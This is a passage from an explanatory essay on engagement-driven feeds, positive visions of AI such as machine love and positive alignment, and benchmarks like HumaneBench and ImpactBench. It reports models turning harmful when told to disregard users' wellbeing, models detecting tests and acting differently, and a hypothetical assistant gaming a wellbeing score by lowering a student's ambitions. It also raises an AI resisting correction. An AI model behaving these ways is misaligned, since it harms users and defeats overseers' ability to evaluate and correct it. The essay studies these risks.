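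Lehman also worries that if everyone used such a system, many might end up in the same philosophical dead end, for example if recommending Ayn Rand were the easiest way to give people a life-changing experience. One remedy is to let readers choose how they want to change. Someone could tell the system that they would love to appreciate *Ulysses* one day, and ask what to read first. It is harder to judge whether a change in a reader is good. Lehman described this as initial work, so there is no evidence yet on whether readers would stay with such a service.

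Konrad Kording at the University of Pennsylvania has a broader plan, *System 2 Recommenders*, which takes its name from psychologists' distinction between impulsive (System 1) and reflective (System 2) thinking. He proposes to build prototypes that serve people's long-term goals, datasets that separate what people click on from what they value on reflection, and browser extensions that put the results to use. Such datasets would help with the problem that made the phrase "changed my life" fail. The proposal has no results yet. A university doesn't need advertising revenue, so it can build a feed that people use less, but it will still have to persuade them to start using it.

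### What would make a company switch?

A company has a selfish reason to improve its feed if users who are treated badly eventually leave. YouTube reduced the ranking of videos it considered "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5 per cent less, but after three months they were watching more than people with the old ranking. Facebook removed many of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active than other users, but after two years it was less active.

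Companies usually test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Tests that short would have led YouTube to reject its change and Facebook to approve removing its controls. Longer tests would therefore bring some companies closer to their users' interests without reducing their profits. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, moreish content likewise lengthens visits until people stop coming.

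But people can also stay with a product that makes them worse off. The students who would have paid to rid their campus of TikTok wouldn't have quit on their own, so a company that looked only at whether they came back would have seen no problem. A company also gains little from reducing hostility in society, because most of the benefit goes to people who will never know which feed was responsible.

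Outside pressure matters more for benefits like these. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms also care about quality because of advertisers, app stores, regulators and the press. Research can embarrass a company into acting. After the study of X and its users' values came out, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said the platform had cut its recommendations of "rage-bait" to about a tenth, according to the Chinese news report *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (IT之家, 2026). X had not officially responded to the study at the time.

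Competition could help too, if people could change their feed without leaving their friends. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's team are building GreenEarth, free software that will let users of Bluesky and related apps choose or create feeds of this kind. They announced it in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a Challenge blog post on the results. GreenEarth will show whether people choose such feeds when nobody is paying them, though most users of most platforms never change the default.

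The same habit weakens laws that rely on choice. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't depend on profiling the user. On Twitter in 2022, between 1 and 10 per cent of users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. The Act also requires these platforms to assess and reduce serious risks to users' wellbeing and to public debate, and this duty covers the feed that everyone else sees. In the United States, states have gone to court, including Massachusetts, which sued Meta in 2023. That case made public the company's figures on hidden like counts and its finding that changing notification settings was "overwhelming" for young users.

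A ban on ranking by engagement would be simpler to enforce, but it could backfire. When researchers gave people chronological feeds during the 2020 election, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram, because those feeds dropped the quality controls built into the normal ranking. Regulators could instead require large platforms to test major changes for months, measure more than use, and let outsiders see the results. Facebook's survey of 100,000 people would have been a good start if the company had disclosed it, but the public learned of it from a leak.

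## What do positive visions of AI propose?

A positive vision of AI describes the good that AI should bring about, beyond the harms it should avoid. Some researchers start from such a vision rather than from improvements to an existing product, such as less hostile feeds and better surveys. The main visions differ in what they would have AI do, for whom, and how.

A service for lonely people shows the differences. Suppose someone has moved to a new town for work, knows nobody there, and opens an app most evenings to ask for someone to talk to. An individually aligned AI would talk to them pleasantly for as long as they liked. This may not help much, since four weeks with a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on loneliness in the British trial by Kirk and colleagues. It may also affect the neighbours, because if enough people spend their evenings this way, the choir closes and the pub quiz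 has too few teams. Anyone who would rather go out then has fewer people to meet, and each user may be right to stay in because so little is going on.

The newcomer could therefore choose chats that do them little good, which is the individual gap. They could also be harmed by the combined effects of loyal assistants, which is a collective gap. Five proposals bear on these problems. They agree on much, but Joel Lehman wrote or co-wrote three of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

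### Is preventing harm enough?

Lehman and Amanda Ngo, a coach and former product manager at the AI company Elicit, argue in The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* that preventing harm is not enough when a technology changes the institution it enters. Their clearest example is schools. A school can ban AI from essays or use it to raise graduation rates, but both responses keep the old assignments and measures, while its pupils will graduate into a different world from the one it prepares them for. The school has to decide what it values, such as critical thinking or a sense of belonging, and then work out how to teach it when AI can write the essay. An AI tutor that questions pupils about their reasoning might teach critical thinking better than the essay did.

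Companionship raises the same difficulty. A developer can stop a companion app from encouraging self-harm or pretending to be human, but an app that follows every such rule could still leave the newcomer as lonely as before, because these rules don't define the purpose of companionship.

Lehman and Ngo divide the work into four tasks: decide where we want to go, measure how AI affects wellbeing, train models that can support it, and deploy them so that they do. For the lonely newcomer, residents and psychologists might first discuss what they want from such a service. Researchers would then study its users over time, developers would train a model on examples from counsellors, and a company or charity would run it. They would repeat the process as they learned more. Lehman and Ngo find companion apps such as Replika unsettling but perhaps unavoidable, and think some users may benefit. They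 suggest a companion could help people practise the social skills they need to make friends, or a separate service could help people give up a companion that is holding them back.

*Positive Alignment*, the 2026 proposal by Laukkonen and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI alignment with psychology. For most of the twentieth century, psychologists mainly studied and treated illness. They got good at it, but tests for depression don't show what makes a life good. Positive psychology added the study of strengths, purpose and relationships, and some of its methods also reduced psychiatric symptoms. Laukkonen and colleagues hope that training a model to support people will likewise make it less sycophantic, so that developers no longer have to deal with each bad behavior separately after it has done damage.

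One positive vision of AI, called positive alignment, describes an AI's behaviour as movement across a landscape. Harmful habits, such as flattery and manipulation, are hollows that the AI can fall into, and safety rules are hills that keep it out of them. The wide plain between the hills is behaviour that is merely "not-unsafe", which would include harmless chat every night for ten years. Positive alignment would add hollows for good behaviour, so that the AI tends to settle into helping the newcomer build a life among other people.

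Laukkonen and colleagues use an analogy to suggest that an AI with a good aim avoids bad habits as a side effect, but they report no experiment showing this. Giving an AI an aim also carries a risk that a list of prohibitions does not, because a developer who picks the wrong aim will draw every user towards it. Laukkonen and colleagues argue more convincingly that safety rules already contain values that nobody discusses. A model may refuse to explain how to build a bomb but help to make a factory farm more efficient, because somebody decided that only the bomb counts as harm. Lists of prohibitions also get harder to write as AIs act more independently in situations that nobody foresaw.

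### Love as a skill

*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) gives the most detailed account of how an AI should treat one person. It draws on *The Art of Loving* (1956), in which the psychologist Erich Fromm describes love as a skill that people learn, not only a feeling. An AI might have the skill without the feeling. Fromm identified four parts of the skill, and the last column of the table applies them to the newcomer.

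| Part | What Fromm meant | What the service might do |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Active concern for someone's life and growth | Judge its success by whether the user's life is getting fuller, not by time spent in the app |
| Responsibility | Being able and ready to respond | Ask how the evening went, and give the user a way to say they regret it |
| Respect | Wanting someone to grow in their own way and for their own sake | Accept that this user wants two close friends and not a busy diary |
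| Knowledge | An understanding that deepens over time | Notice that the user turns down invitations for fear of being unwelcome |

The four parts limit one another. Someone who cares and is ready to act may start running another person's life, and Fromm thought respect prevented this.

Lehman's AI would not pretend to be fond of anyone. One reason is that faking emotion, or replacing human relationships, is ethically risky and may be unnecessary. Another is that the systems with the most influence on people in 2023 were feeds and search engines, which have no personality through which to express affection but can still select what people see. In Lehman's example, a social network could help lonely people find one another instead of offering them an AI companion. That would also keep the choir going, although Lehman designed machine love for the individual user.

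Lehman tested the four parts in Maslow's Gridworld, the simulated board on which an agent looks for ways to meet its needs, using OpenAI's language model davinci-003. For the test of care, a program turned the agent's movements into plain sentences. In the harmful environment, a typical stretch was 75 minutes at work, 280 minutes browsing social media and 75 minutes eating, over and over. The language model summarised this record and then judged, as a thoughtful friend might, whether the person was growing and flourishing. It consistently answered no for the harmful environment and yes for the supportive one. When Lehman used a search to redesign the board so that a yes was more likely, the agent met more of its needs than in either the harmful or the supportive environment.

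The model relied on the generalization that hours of social media are bad for people, which is sometimes false. To test this, Lehman simulated two kinds of user who spent equally long online: some scrolled compulsively and felt worse for it, while others had found a supportive community of creative people. A judge that only watched them rated both kinds as doing badly. A version that asked each user a few questions, as responsibility and respect require, reliably told them apart. It also told one unhappy user it was "sorry to hear that", the kind of simulated feeling Lehman wanted to avoid.

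In the experiment on knowledge, the model read diaries by simulated people who were dating and guessed whether each partner feared abandonment, avoided closeness or was secure. Lehman counted only confident guesses made after at least four entries. Among these, the model made no mistakes about couples in which one partner feared abandonment and the other avoided closeness, or about couples in which both were secure. But when an insecure person was dating a secure one, it usually judged the insecure partner to be secure too.

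No people took part in these tests. A language model wrote what the users said and also judged it, so it may have recognised its own idea of an addict. The tests show that a 2023 model could already work with psychological concepts, but not that such a service would help anyone. Asking users how they are also has a known weakness. In the trials of sycophantic chatbots, people preferred the version that served them slightly worse, so a newcomer who enjoys the nightly chats may sincerely report that all is well even if another service would help more.

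### Whose idea of growth?

Laukkonen and colleagues define positive alignment as building AI that remains safe and cooperative while actively supporting human and ecological flourishing. They say this support should allow for different values and contexts, and that users should decide what form it takes. They compare the AI to a doctor or lawyer, who knows more than the client and gives advice but lets the client decide.

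The newcomer might choose between settings when signing up. One would only provide conversation, while another would help them make friends and hold them to that goal. If they chose the second and later wanted to chat instead of going to choir practice, the AI could remind them what they had asked for. Laukkonen and colleagues call this "consented guidance" and contrast it with goals that somebody else imposes. They accept that some people will want an AI that simply follows instructions.

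Positive alignment in this form is close to individual alignment with a better account of what the user intends, but developers also aim for the user's growth and test for it. An assistant that only follows intentions can succeed at the nightly chat while its user slowly loses the habit of talking to people. Laukkonen and colleagues would count that as a failure, since they want to know whether an AI is a scaffold for growth or a crutch.

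An older proposal would go far beyond what any user intends. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, suggested that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what humanity would want if people knew more, thought more clearly and had longer to reflect. He reasoned that the AI should work this out rather than follow people's present wishes, because those are confused, ignorant and sometimes self-destructive.

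Like Yudkowsky, Laukkonen and colleagues distrust people's present wishes. But they are concerned with the AI that people use now, which many organisations make for many purposes, while he is concerned with one superintelligence that shapes the future. Unlike him, they do not assume that wiser people would end up agreeing. On loneliness, for example, Yudkowsky's AI would look for humanity's considered answer, whereas positive alignment would let one town build a service around its churches and another build one around its football clubs, and would let both change their minds later.

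This is more modest and easier to start on, but it lacks the answer to conflicts between visions that Yudkowsky's proposal was meant to provide. If one group's idea of a good life makes another's harder, asking each user what they want won't settle the matter. Laukkonen and colleagues rely on institutions to handle such conflicts, with many centres of oversight instead of one. They also want groups of AI agents to learn norms such as reciprocity, and markets to reward agents for cooperating. Séb Krier, who proposed the personal bargaining agents, is a co-author, so positive alignment is partly an attempt to improve loyal agents rather than replace them.

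### Changing what companies get paid for

Suppose a newcomer uses an app to make friends. The app records minutes of conversation, its managers count daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. At each step, somebody replaces what the user cares about with a number that is easier to handle. An AI perfectly aligned with the company will pursue the company's number. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) concludes that developers cannot secure good outcomes by aligning AIs one at a time, and proposes aligning AI together with the companies, markets and governments that direct it.

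Edelman and colleagues think part of the problem is how these institutions record what people value. A list of preferences leaves out people's reasons, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had already objected. A written principle such as "help users feel connected" is little better, since an AI could take it as a reason to chat for longer. Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value", which also record why something matters and how it relates to other things a person values. A thick model might record that connection includes being known and needed by somebody, and that talking is only a means to it. An AI using this model could recognise that ninety minutes of chat had not provided the connection the user wanted. Like a grammar, the model limits what can count as a value but leaves people to decide which values they hold.

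The best-developed example comes from Klingefjord and colleagues, whose work Edelman and colleagues describe. A language model interviewed people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some began with a position like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". When asked what they would pay attention to in making such a choice, they mentioned, for example, whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether moving from one of these values to another would make someone wiser in that situation. The researchers combined the judgments into a "moral graph", which software uses to identify the values that people consider wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

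This is impressive agreement on such a divisive subject, but people can consider a process fair without its result being wise. Edelman and colleagues warn that in long conversations with an AI, people may accept values that the AI suggested, which could also happen in these interviews. Someone who firmly believes that scripture settles the question might also deny that their answer was a slogan with a deeper value behind it.

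To correct the company's incentives, they propose a new kind of intermediary that would represent thousands of users. It would pay suppliers through outcome contracts, based on how much the suppliers improve those users' lives, as the users themselves understand improvement. Suppose the companion app now charges £10 a month. The table uses invented figures to compare the app's income from two users under that monthly fee and under an outcome contract.

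| How the company earns money | User makes friends and leaves after 3 months | User stays lonely and subscribes for 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| £10 a month | £30 | £240 |
| £2 a month, plus £250 if the user has friends a year after joining | £256 | £48 |

Whenever the company succeeds, it loses £210 under the subscription but gains £208 under the contract. It was not obvious how bargaining between personal agents could produce a company that would pay for a lonely person to make friends. The intermediary would do this with its members' money.

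The contract is hard to write well. If 40 in every 100 newcomers would have made friends within a year anyway, the company collects £10,000 for doing nothing. The intermediary would have to compare its members with similar people who did not use the app, and pay only for the difference. It would also have to stop the company from coaching users to give the right answers. Another problem is that the contract pays for each customer separately, while friendships depend on what everyone else in town is doing. A contract for the whole town might reward the company for keeping the choir going. Edelman and colleagues list the cost of measurement, resistance to manipulation and the way people's flourishing depends on their community as open problems. They describe work on thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

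### A vision of results

The best-known positive vision of AI is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. It focuses much more on what AI might achieve than on how an AI should treat its users. Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and describes what would happen in the next five to ten years if everything went right.

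Amodei is most confident about medicine, where AI could run and improve the whole research process rather than only analyse data. The essay predicts cures for most mental illness, at least a 95 per cent fall in cancer deaths, and eventually a human lifespan of about 150 years. Amodei also hopes that poor countries' economies could grow by 20 per cent a year, but calls this a dream scenario. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, because it can help both sides in a conflict. The essay therefore proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI and share its benefits with countries that join the coalition.

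In this future, treatment might cure the newcomer's depression or social anxiety, and an "AI coach" would study how they deal with other people and help them do better. Both could narrow the individual gap, partly by changing the person who chooses. The town gets less attention. Amodei expects people to find meaning mostly in relationships, and argues that an activity doesn't lose its point because an AI could do it better. This is convincing for cycling up a mountain, which anyone can enjoy whatever other people prefer. But friendship takes somebody else who wants your company, so you lose out if your neighbours find an AI easier to talk to, even if you never use one.

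Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), puts more emphasis on risks. It opens with a scene from the film *Contact* in which a scientist wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its own technological adolescence. Quartz lists bioterrorism, autocracy, upheaval at work and concentrated wealth among the risks the essay covers. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* contrasts its focus on guardrails with the optimistic blueprint of his 2024 essay, although in *Fortune*, Kahn (2026) recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. The new emphasis is consistent with the 2024 essay, which explained that Anthropic would keep talking mostly about risks because market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, while the risks depended more on what people did.

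The table sets out what each of the five would add to an AI that already does what its user intends.

| Proposal | Addition to individual alignment | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Lehman and Ngo | A decision about what an institution is for, before AI changes it | Both, with fewer means for the collective gap |
| Machine love | Attention to whether the user is growing, in the user's own terms | Individual |
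| Positive alignment | Long-term aims that the user chooses, and agents that cooperate | Mainly individual; collective through institutions |
| Full-stack alignment | New incentives for companies, markets and governments | Both |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Goals for medicine, poverty, government and work | Individual in part; collective left mostly to politics |

### Too vague to use?

Critics can fairly say that "flourishing" is too vague to build anything with. Laukkonen and colleagues admit that aligning AI with it is "currently poorly-defined", and that any version will strike many people as less than ideal or even harmful. Amodei concedes that his essay's ideas about government are somewhat vague and may be unrealistically utopian.

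Lehman and Ngo reply that people have never agreed on a theory of the good life but have often lived one anyway. Most accounts agree on some parts of it, such as close relationships, engaging work and a sense of growth. Their reply is persuasive when the task is narrow. Almost everyone would agree that the newcomer is better off with a few friends, so a service can aim for that without settling what a good life is. The reply is much less persuasive for schools or politics, where people disagree about the aim itself.

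A vague vision also lets a company claim to support flourishing whatever it does. A useful vision has to be specific enough that people can tell if it fails, and "AI that helps you thrive" is not. The outcome contract is specific enough, because after a year people can check whether the users have friends. Much of Amodei's essay is too, because it attaches numbers and rough dates to its hopes for medicine.

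### Who would pay for it?

A company that follows a positive vision may lose money, as the companion app would under its subscription. Lehman and Ngo accept that profit and engagement now drive AI development. They suggest that outsiders audit products and publish the results so that customers and regulators can pressure companies. They also suggest that developers adopt legal forms such as the public benefit corporation. They hope that large laboratories would copy a successful small service, much as other developers adopted learning from human feedback after OpenAI built it into its language models.

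Human feedback spread quickly because it made models more pleasant and useful to the people paying for them. A method that leads satisfied customers to leave after three months would not have that reason to spread. Audits would help only if users or regulators acted on them. The contracts proposed in Full-stack alignment are a better answer because they would change what the company earns, but nobody has yet shown that they work for something like friendship.

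### Should safety come first?

Another objection is that developers should not train an AI to pursue something as complicated as a good life if they can't yet get it to reliably do what people ask. An AI with its own idea of what is good for people might also resist correction when that idea is wrong. People can stop an obedient AI that has made a mistake about their interests.

Laukkonen and colleagues grant much of this. They treat alignment with intentions as a building block and put safety in the first half of their definition. They acknowledge that preventing harm is easier to check and agree on than promoting flourishing. The share of harmful requests that models refuse has risen from almost zero in the earliest language models to more than 97 per cent, and no comparable figure exists for flourishing. They disagree only about the order, and want researchers to work on both at once.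 Amodei goes further towards the objection and describes the risks as all that stands between humanity and a fundamentally positive future.

Waiting also has drawbacks, because companies are selling AI companions now and people are forming habits around them that will be hard to change later, as they did with social media. Yet the case for putting safety first gets stronger as an AI gains power. A service that nags the newcomer about choir practice can be wrong without doing much damage, since the newcomer can switch it off. An AI that ran a country's health system on a mistaken idea of flourishing would be much harder to stop. Developers can reasonably try out positive aims in small services that people are free to leave, while insisting that more powerful systems accept correction before anyone trusts them to pursue a vision of the good.

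## Can an AI be trained and tested for its effect on flourishing?

A developer who gives an AI a positive aim, such as helping newcomers to a town make friends, has to find out whether the AI is achieving it. In coding or mathematics, a program can often check an answer in seconds, but it may take years to see whether somebody's life has improved, and most of the evidence lies outside the app.

### Four levels of measurement

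In their essay for The Gradient, Lehman and Ngo propose measuring AI at four levels, from what a model can do by itself to what happens to the people who use it. Their example is respect for autonomy, a person's ability to direct their own life.

| Level | What to look for | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The model can tell how skilled a user is | Compare its guesses with known skill levels |
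| Behaviours | It asks questions that help the user think, instead of just answering | Conversations with simulated users, or comparison with experts' answers |
| Usage | People get help with tasks they find meaningful but still do them | Surveys of users |
| Impacts | People feel empowered and achieve their goals | Psychological questionnaires for users and the wider population |

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. An AI tutor that accurately assesses a pupil's algebra may still hand over the answer. If it asks questions instead, the pupil may switch to a chatbot that just gives the answer. Measurement also gets slower and more expensive towards the bottom of the table, and most tests of AI go no further than behaviours.

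To measure an AI's effect on flourishing, researchers can use questionnaires from psychology. In those based on Martin Seligman's PERMA framework, people answer questions about positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement, such as how often they become absorbed in what they are doing. The psychologist Carol Ryff's scales measure how far people agree with statements about their autonomy, personal growth, purpose, relationships, self-acceptance and ability to manage daily life. The Global Flourishing Study follows about 200,000 people in 22 countries, who report how satisfied they are with life, whether they worry about monthly expenses, and whether they can give up some happiness now for more later.

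The choice of questionnaire can change the result. A medical student in a gruelling year may report low mood but plenty of personal growth, and would look worse on a mood survey than on Ryff's scales, which include growth.

### The benchmarks so far

Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other faith groups, released the Flourishing AI Benchmark in July 2025 (Gloo, *New Flourishing AI Benchmark Measures Performance of Top LLMs*, 2025). *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) describes its 1,229 questions on character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, money and faith. About seven in ten have a correct answer, and many of these come from tests of subjects such as anatomy and philosophy. The rest ask for advice, which language models playing experts grade against a checklist. The models also mark how well answers deal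 with areas other than their main subject, as when advice on pensions mentions talking to one's family.

The score for each area is the geometric mean of the three marks:

score = (correct answers × advice × links to other areas)^(1/3)

OpenAI's o3 came first, with an overall score of 72 out of 100. For faith, it got 74, 43 and 25. Their geometric mean gives it a faith score of 43, where an ordinary average would give 47. The geometric mean penalises weak marks more heavily, so a model gains less by excelling at one thing and neglecting another.

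Strong models scored only slightly higher than weak ones for advice. Averaged over the seven areas, o3 got 74 for advice, and Llama 3.2 1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, got 68. On the questions with correct answers, o3 got 79 and Llama got 25. The judges probably reward a kind and sensible tone that almost any chatbot can produce, though the small model may actually give life advice almost as well as o3.

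*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) reports results from December 2025 on a revised set of 807 questions, more than half of which ask for advice. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 shared first place with 85. When the judges applied Christian criteria to the same questions, the average across 20 models fell from 78 to 61, both Groks fell to 63, and a Qwen model took first place with 70. One typical answer advised a hurt friend to forgive for the sake of their own healing, and lost marks for leaving out scripture and reconciliation. Scores for faith fell by 31 points, but those for health fell by only 5. A flourishing score therefore depends partly on how closely a model's answers match the views of whoever wrote the criteria, though much less for health than for faith.

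HumaneBench tests how easily an instruction can make a model act against its users' interests. Its maker, the public benefit corporation Building Humane Technology (Rumage, 2025), gave 15 models 800 scenarios, and all of them behaved acceptably under normal conditions. When told to disregard people's wellbeing, two-thirds began to act harmfully, according to ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails*. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to behave acceptably. This matters because the companies that build apps on these models write instructions that users often never see.

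*MoReBench* (2025) tests how well models reason about moral dilemmas, regardless of what they conclude. Moral philosophy experts wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 cases, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. Each criterion is weighted from −3 (very harmful to the answer) to +3 (essential), and a language model checks which criteria the reasoning meets. To see whether the criteria favoured one side, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two sets scored about the same (0.53 and 0.55). Neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, coding and science predicted its score. A model that can reason well about moral dilemmas may still flatter its users.

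In October 2026, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues published a much broader test, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. It combines material from 26 benchmarks, including HumaneBench and the Flourishing AI Benchmark, into 809 yes-or-no checks. Some test for helpful behaviour, such as encouraging users to reflect, and others for harmful behaviour, such as undermining a user's other relationships. Each check has three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. The team ran them all on ten models, producing 48,540 conversations of up to six turns. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user and tried to make the model fail, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the result.

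| Area | Showed the helpful behaviour | Avoided the harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| Social relationships | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skills | 45.9% | 16.3% |
| All areas | 68.7% | 53.1% |

Models did worst on learning. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline, then kept pressing until it wrote the whole essay, "ready to paste in". The benchmark counts this as a failure, although the student got what they asked for. It will sometimes be wrong to penalize a model for doing what the user asks, since an office worker who needs a finished report may have no use for a lesson in writing one.

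The percentages don't show how often models behave this way in ordinary use, because most of the simulated users applied heavy pressure. The judging is also uncertain. When several outside experts rated the same conversations, their majority agreed with the AI judge 83 per cent of the time. The experts agreed with one another least about whether a model was supporting a user's learning, which is close to the area where the models scored worst. The judge came second in the ranking, behind another GPT-5.6 model, so it may have favoured models from its own family.

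### Why a good score says little about lives

Most of these benchmarks grade a single reply to a single message, which can miss what happens in a longer conversation. In another ImpactBench scenario, GPT-5.6 Terra helped a user compare two jobs, but when the user demanded a definite answer, it stopped weighing both sides and wrote, "Turn down this offer." When the user challenged this, it went back to discussing the trade-offs. The model would have passed a test that graded only its first or last reply.

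Six turns are few compared with a year of daily use, and a simulated user has no life that the model could improve. A model can pass a check by suggesting that a lonely user call a friend, but nobody knows whether a real user would make the call. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that passing a test of support for agency does not show that people become more autonomous. They also warn that models increasingly detect tests and may behave differently during them.

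Behaviour that looks helpful may not help. In the four-week British trial by Kirk and colleagues, neither warmth nor willingness to talk about feelings improved people's emotional health, though a benchmark's designers might reasonably give marks for both. If judges and developers share a mistaken idea of what helps people, a model trained on that idea will score well.

### Training for flourishing

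Developers could try to train for flourishing through the data a model learns from, the feedback it gets, the principles it follows and what it remembers about each user. They already use all four, though mostly for other purposes.

AI developers choose training data partly to keep out toxic or illegal material. Laukkonen and colleagues propose also adding more good material, such as supportive conversations and ethical writing from many cultures, and having AI write examples where few exist. Lehman and Ngo suggest biographies and books about psychology. Laukkonen and colleagues cite research in which behaviors a model learned early in training resurfaced after later training meant to remove them. That is a good reason to care about early data, but it doesn't show that a model trained on more biographies would be better for its users. The proposed filters for selecting good material would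 also have to distinguish politeness from real moral depth, which people often fail to do.

Feedback is the method with the most relevant evidence. Developers can already reward traits such as honesty and helpfulness separately instead of combining them into one score. In the mock shop, training on judgments made in hindsight produced a better chatbot. But developers can't wait twenty years to learn whether career advice was good, the way they can wait a few minutes for a shopper to learn whether a television has the right screen. Lehman and Ngo therefore propose using feedback from therapists and counsellors, and early signs that predict long-term wellbeing, such as the quality of someone's close relationships.

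Laukkonen and colleagues suggest another early sign, "scaffolded success", in which an AI helps someone finish a task while building that person's skills to do it alone later. A developer could test this within a month by taking the AI away and setting a similar task. This measure would suit a language tutor well, but an AI that files tax returns should not score lower because its users never learn tax law.

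Developers also widely use written principles. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles, and developers train it on the results. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to care about users' long-term wellbeing and not to encourage reliance that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, it should provide that support while helping them find other sources. As for society, Anthropic wants Claude to help people be "smarter and saner by their own lights" and to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately.

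OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, is closer to individual alignment. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises it around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness, the foundation, means that models should serve what people value, within limits set by OpenAI, and that instructions are usually the clearest sign of what people value.

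Principles like these conflict in practice, for example when honesty would hurt a grieving user. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that an AI judge then settles the conflict in a way nobody can inspect. They propose constitutions that represent these conflicts openly and adapt to the user's situation, but have not built one. Both companies' documents also describe behaviour, so a model could follow either one perfectly without anyone learning how it affected its users.

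Many assistants already remember facts about their users. Laukkonen and colleagues want memory that separates passing requests from long-term projects and gives the projects priority. An assistant that remembered a user's wish to become a doctor could mention tomorrow's exam when the user asked for help with a game. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, ordinary memory of past conversations had no effect on people's health, but nobody had designed it for this purpose. Users would need to be able to see and edit the goals an assistant has stored, because someone who has given up on medicine without telling the assistant would otherwise keep getting reminders about a goal they no longer have.

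### How a wellbeing score would go wrong

Suppose a company trains an assistant to raise its users' reported satisfaction with life. One of them is studying to get into medical school and finds it stressful. As a rough model, let

satisfaction = 10 − (what the student aims for − what the student has achieved)

with everything on a scale from 0 to 10. The student aims for 9 and has achieved 4, so satisfaction is 5. A year of good tutoring might raise achievement to 6 and satisfaction to 7. But a few weeks of sympathetic talk about less demanding careers might lower the aim to 5, which would raise satisfaction to 9. Training by trial and error would favour the sympathetic talk because it works faster and earns a higher score.

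Lehman and Ngo worry about the same kind of failure, in which an AI makes people happy by reducing their agency. This failure would be hard to notice, because the student would sincerely report feeling better and might thank the assistant. A developer also could not just forbid the assistant to discourage anyone, since some people would be happier giving up an aim that is making them miserable.

Lehman and Ngo propose using many different measures, training directly on none of them, and revising them as their faults appear. Suppose the company also asks how much the student feels they are growing. The answer might be 8 after the tutoring and 3 after the sympathetic talk, so the tutoring would now have the higher average, 7.5 to 6. But an assistant rewarded for both answers could persuade the student that giving up medicine was a sign of maturity. The company would do better to include something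 that conversation can't easily change, such as exam results, though these would help assess the effect on this student and not on most other users.

Keeping the measures out of training helps more, because the assistant then gets no reward for finding such tricks. But a company that builds twenty versions of an assistant and releases the one with the best wellbeing score is still selecting for whatever raises the score. Withholding some of the tests from developers makes this harder, and *MoReBench* keeps half of its scenarios private for a similar reason.

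This remedy conflicts with another of Lehman and Ngo's hopes, that wellbeing benchmarks will make developers compete to improve. Companies that compete on a benchmark treat it as a target, even if they never use it to train a model directly. A compromise would be to publish scores for easily checked behaviours, such as whether a model claims to miss its users, and leave broader measures of wellbeing to outside auditors.

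ImpactBench already includes regular revision, and its experts can add, refine or retire checks as evidence changes, according to the MIT Media Lab. But revision makes progress harder to track. The Flourishing AI Benchmark's top score rose from 72 to 85 in five months, but its makers had replaced or removed many of the questions, so changes to the test may explain part of the rise. A more serious problem is that people revise a measure only after noticing that something is wrong. Every questionnaire could miss lowered ambition for years, and it would show up only if somebody had recorded what people wanted at the start.

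### A trial that could measure it

Laukkonen and colleagues call for long studies that track autonomy, skill and resilience as well as mood. One such study could randomly assign new users to one of two assistants built on the same model, without telling them which they had. One assistant would do what users ask, while the other would also be trained to support their long-term aims. A third group would be paid to go without an assistant, because comparing the two versions only with each other would not show whether both made people lonelier.

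The trial should last at least two years. At the start, participants would write down what they hoped to achieve. At the end, they would report which aims they had reached, changed or dropped, and whether they were glad about how things had turned out. Researchers would combine this with the standard questionnaires, a test of what participants could do without AI, and reports from a friend or relative, who might notice changes that the participant had missed. An independent team would choose the main outcome in advance and publish the results whatever they were. It would also watch for users in crisis and stop the trial if one version was clearly doing harm.

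For a good chance (80 per cent) of detecting an effect, each group needs roughly

number of people = 16 / d²

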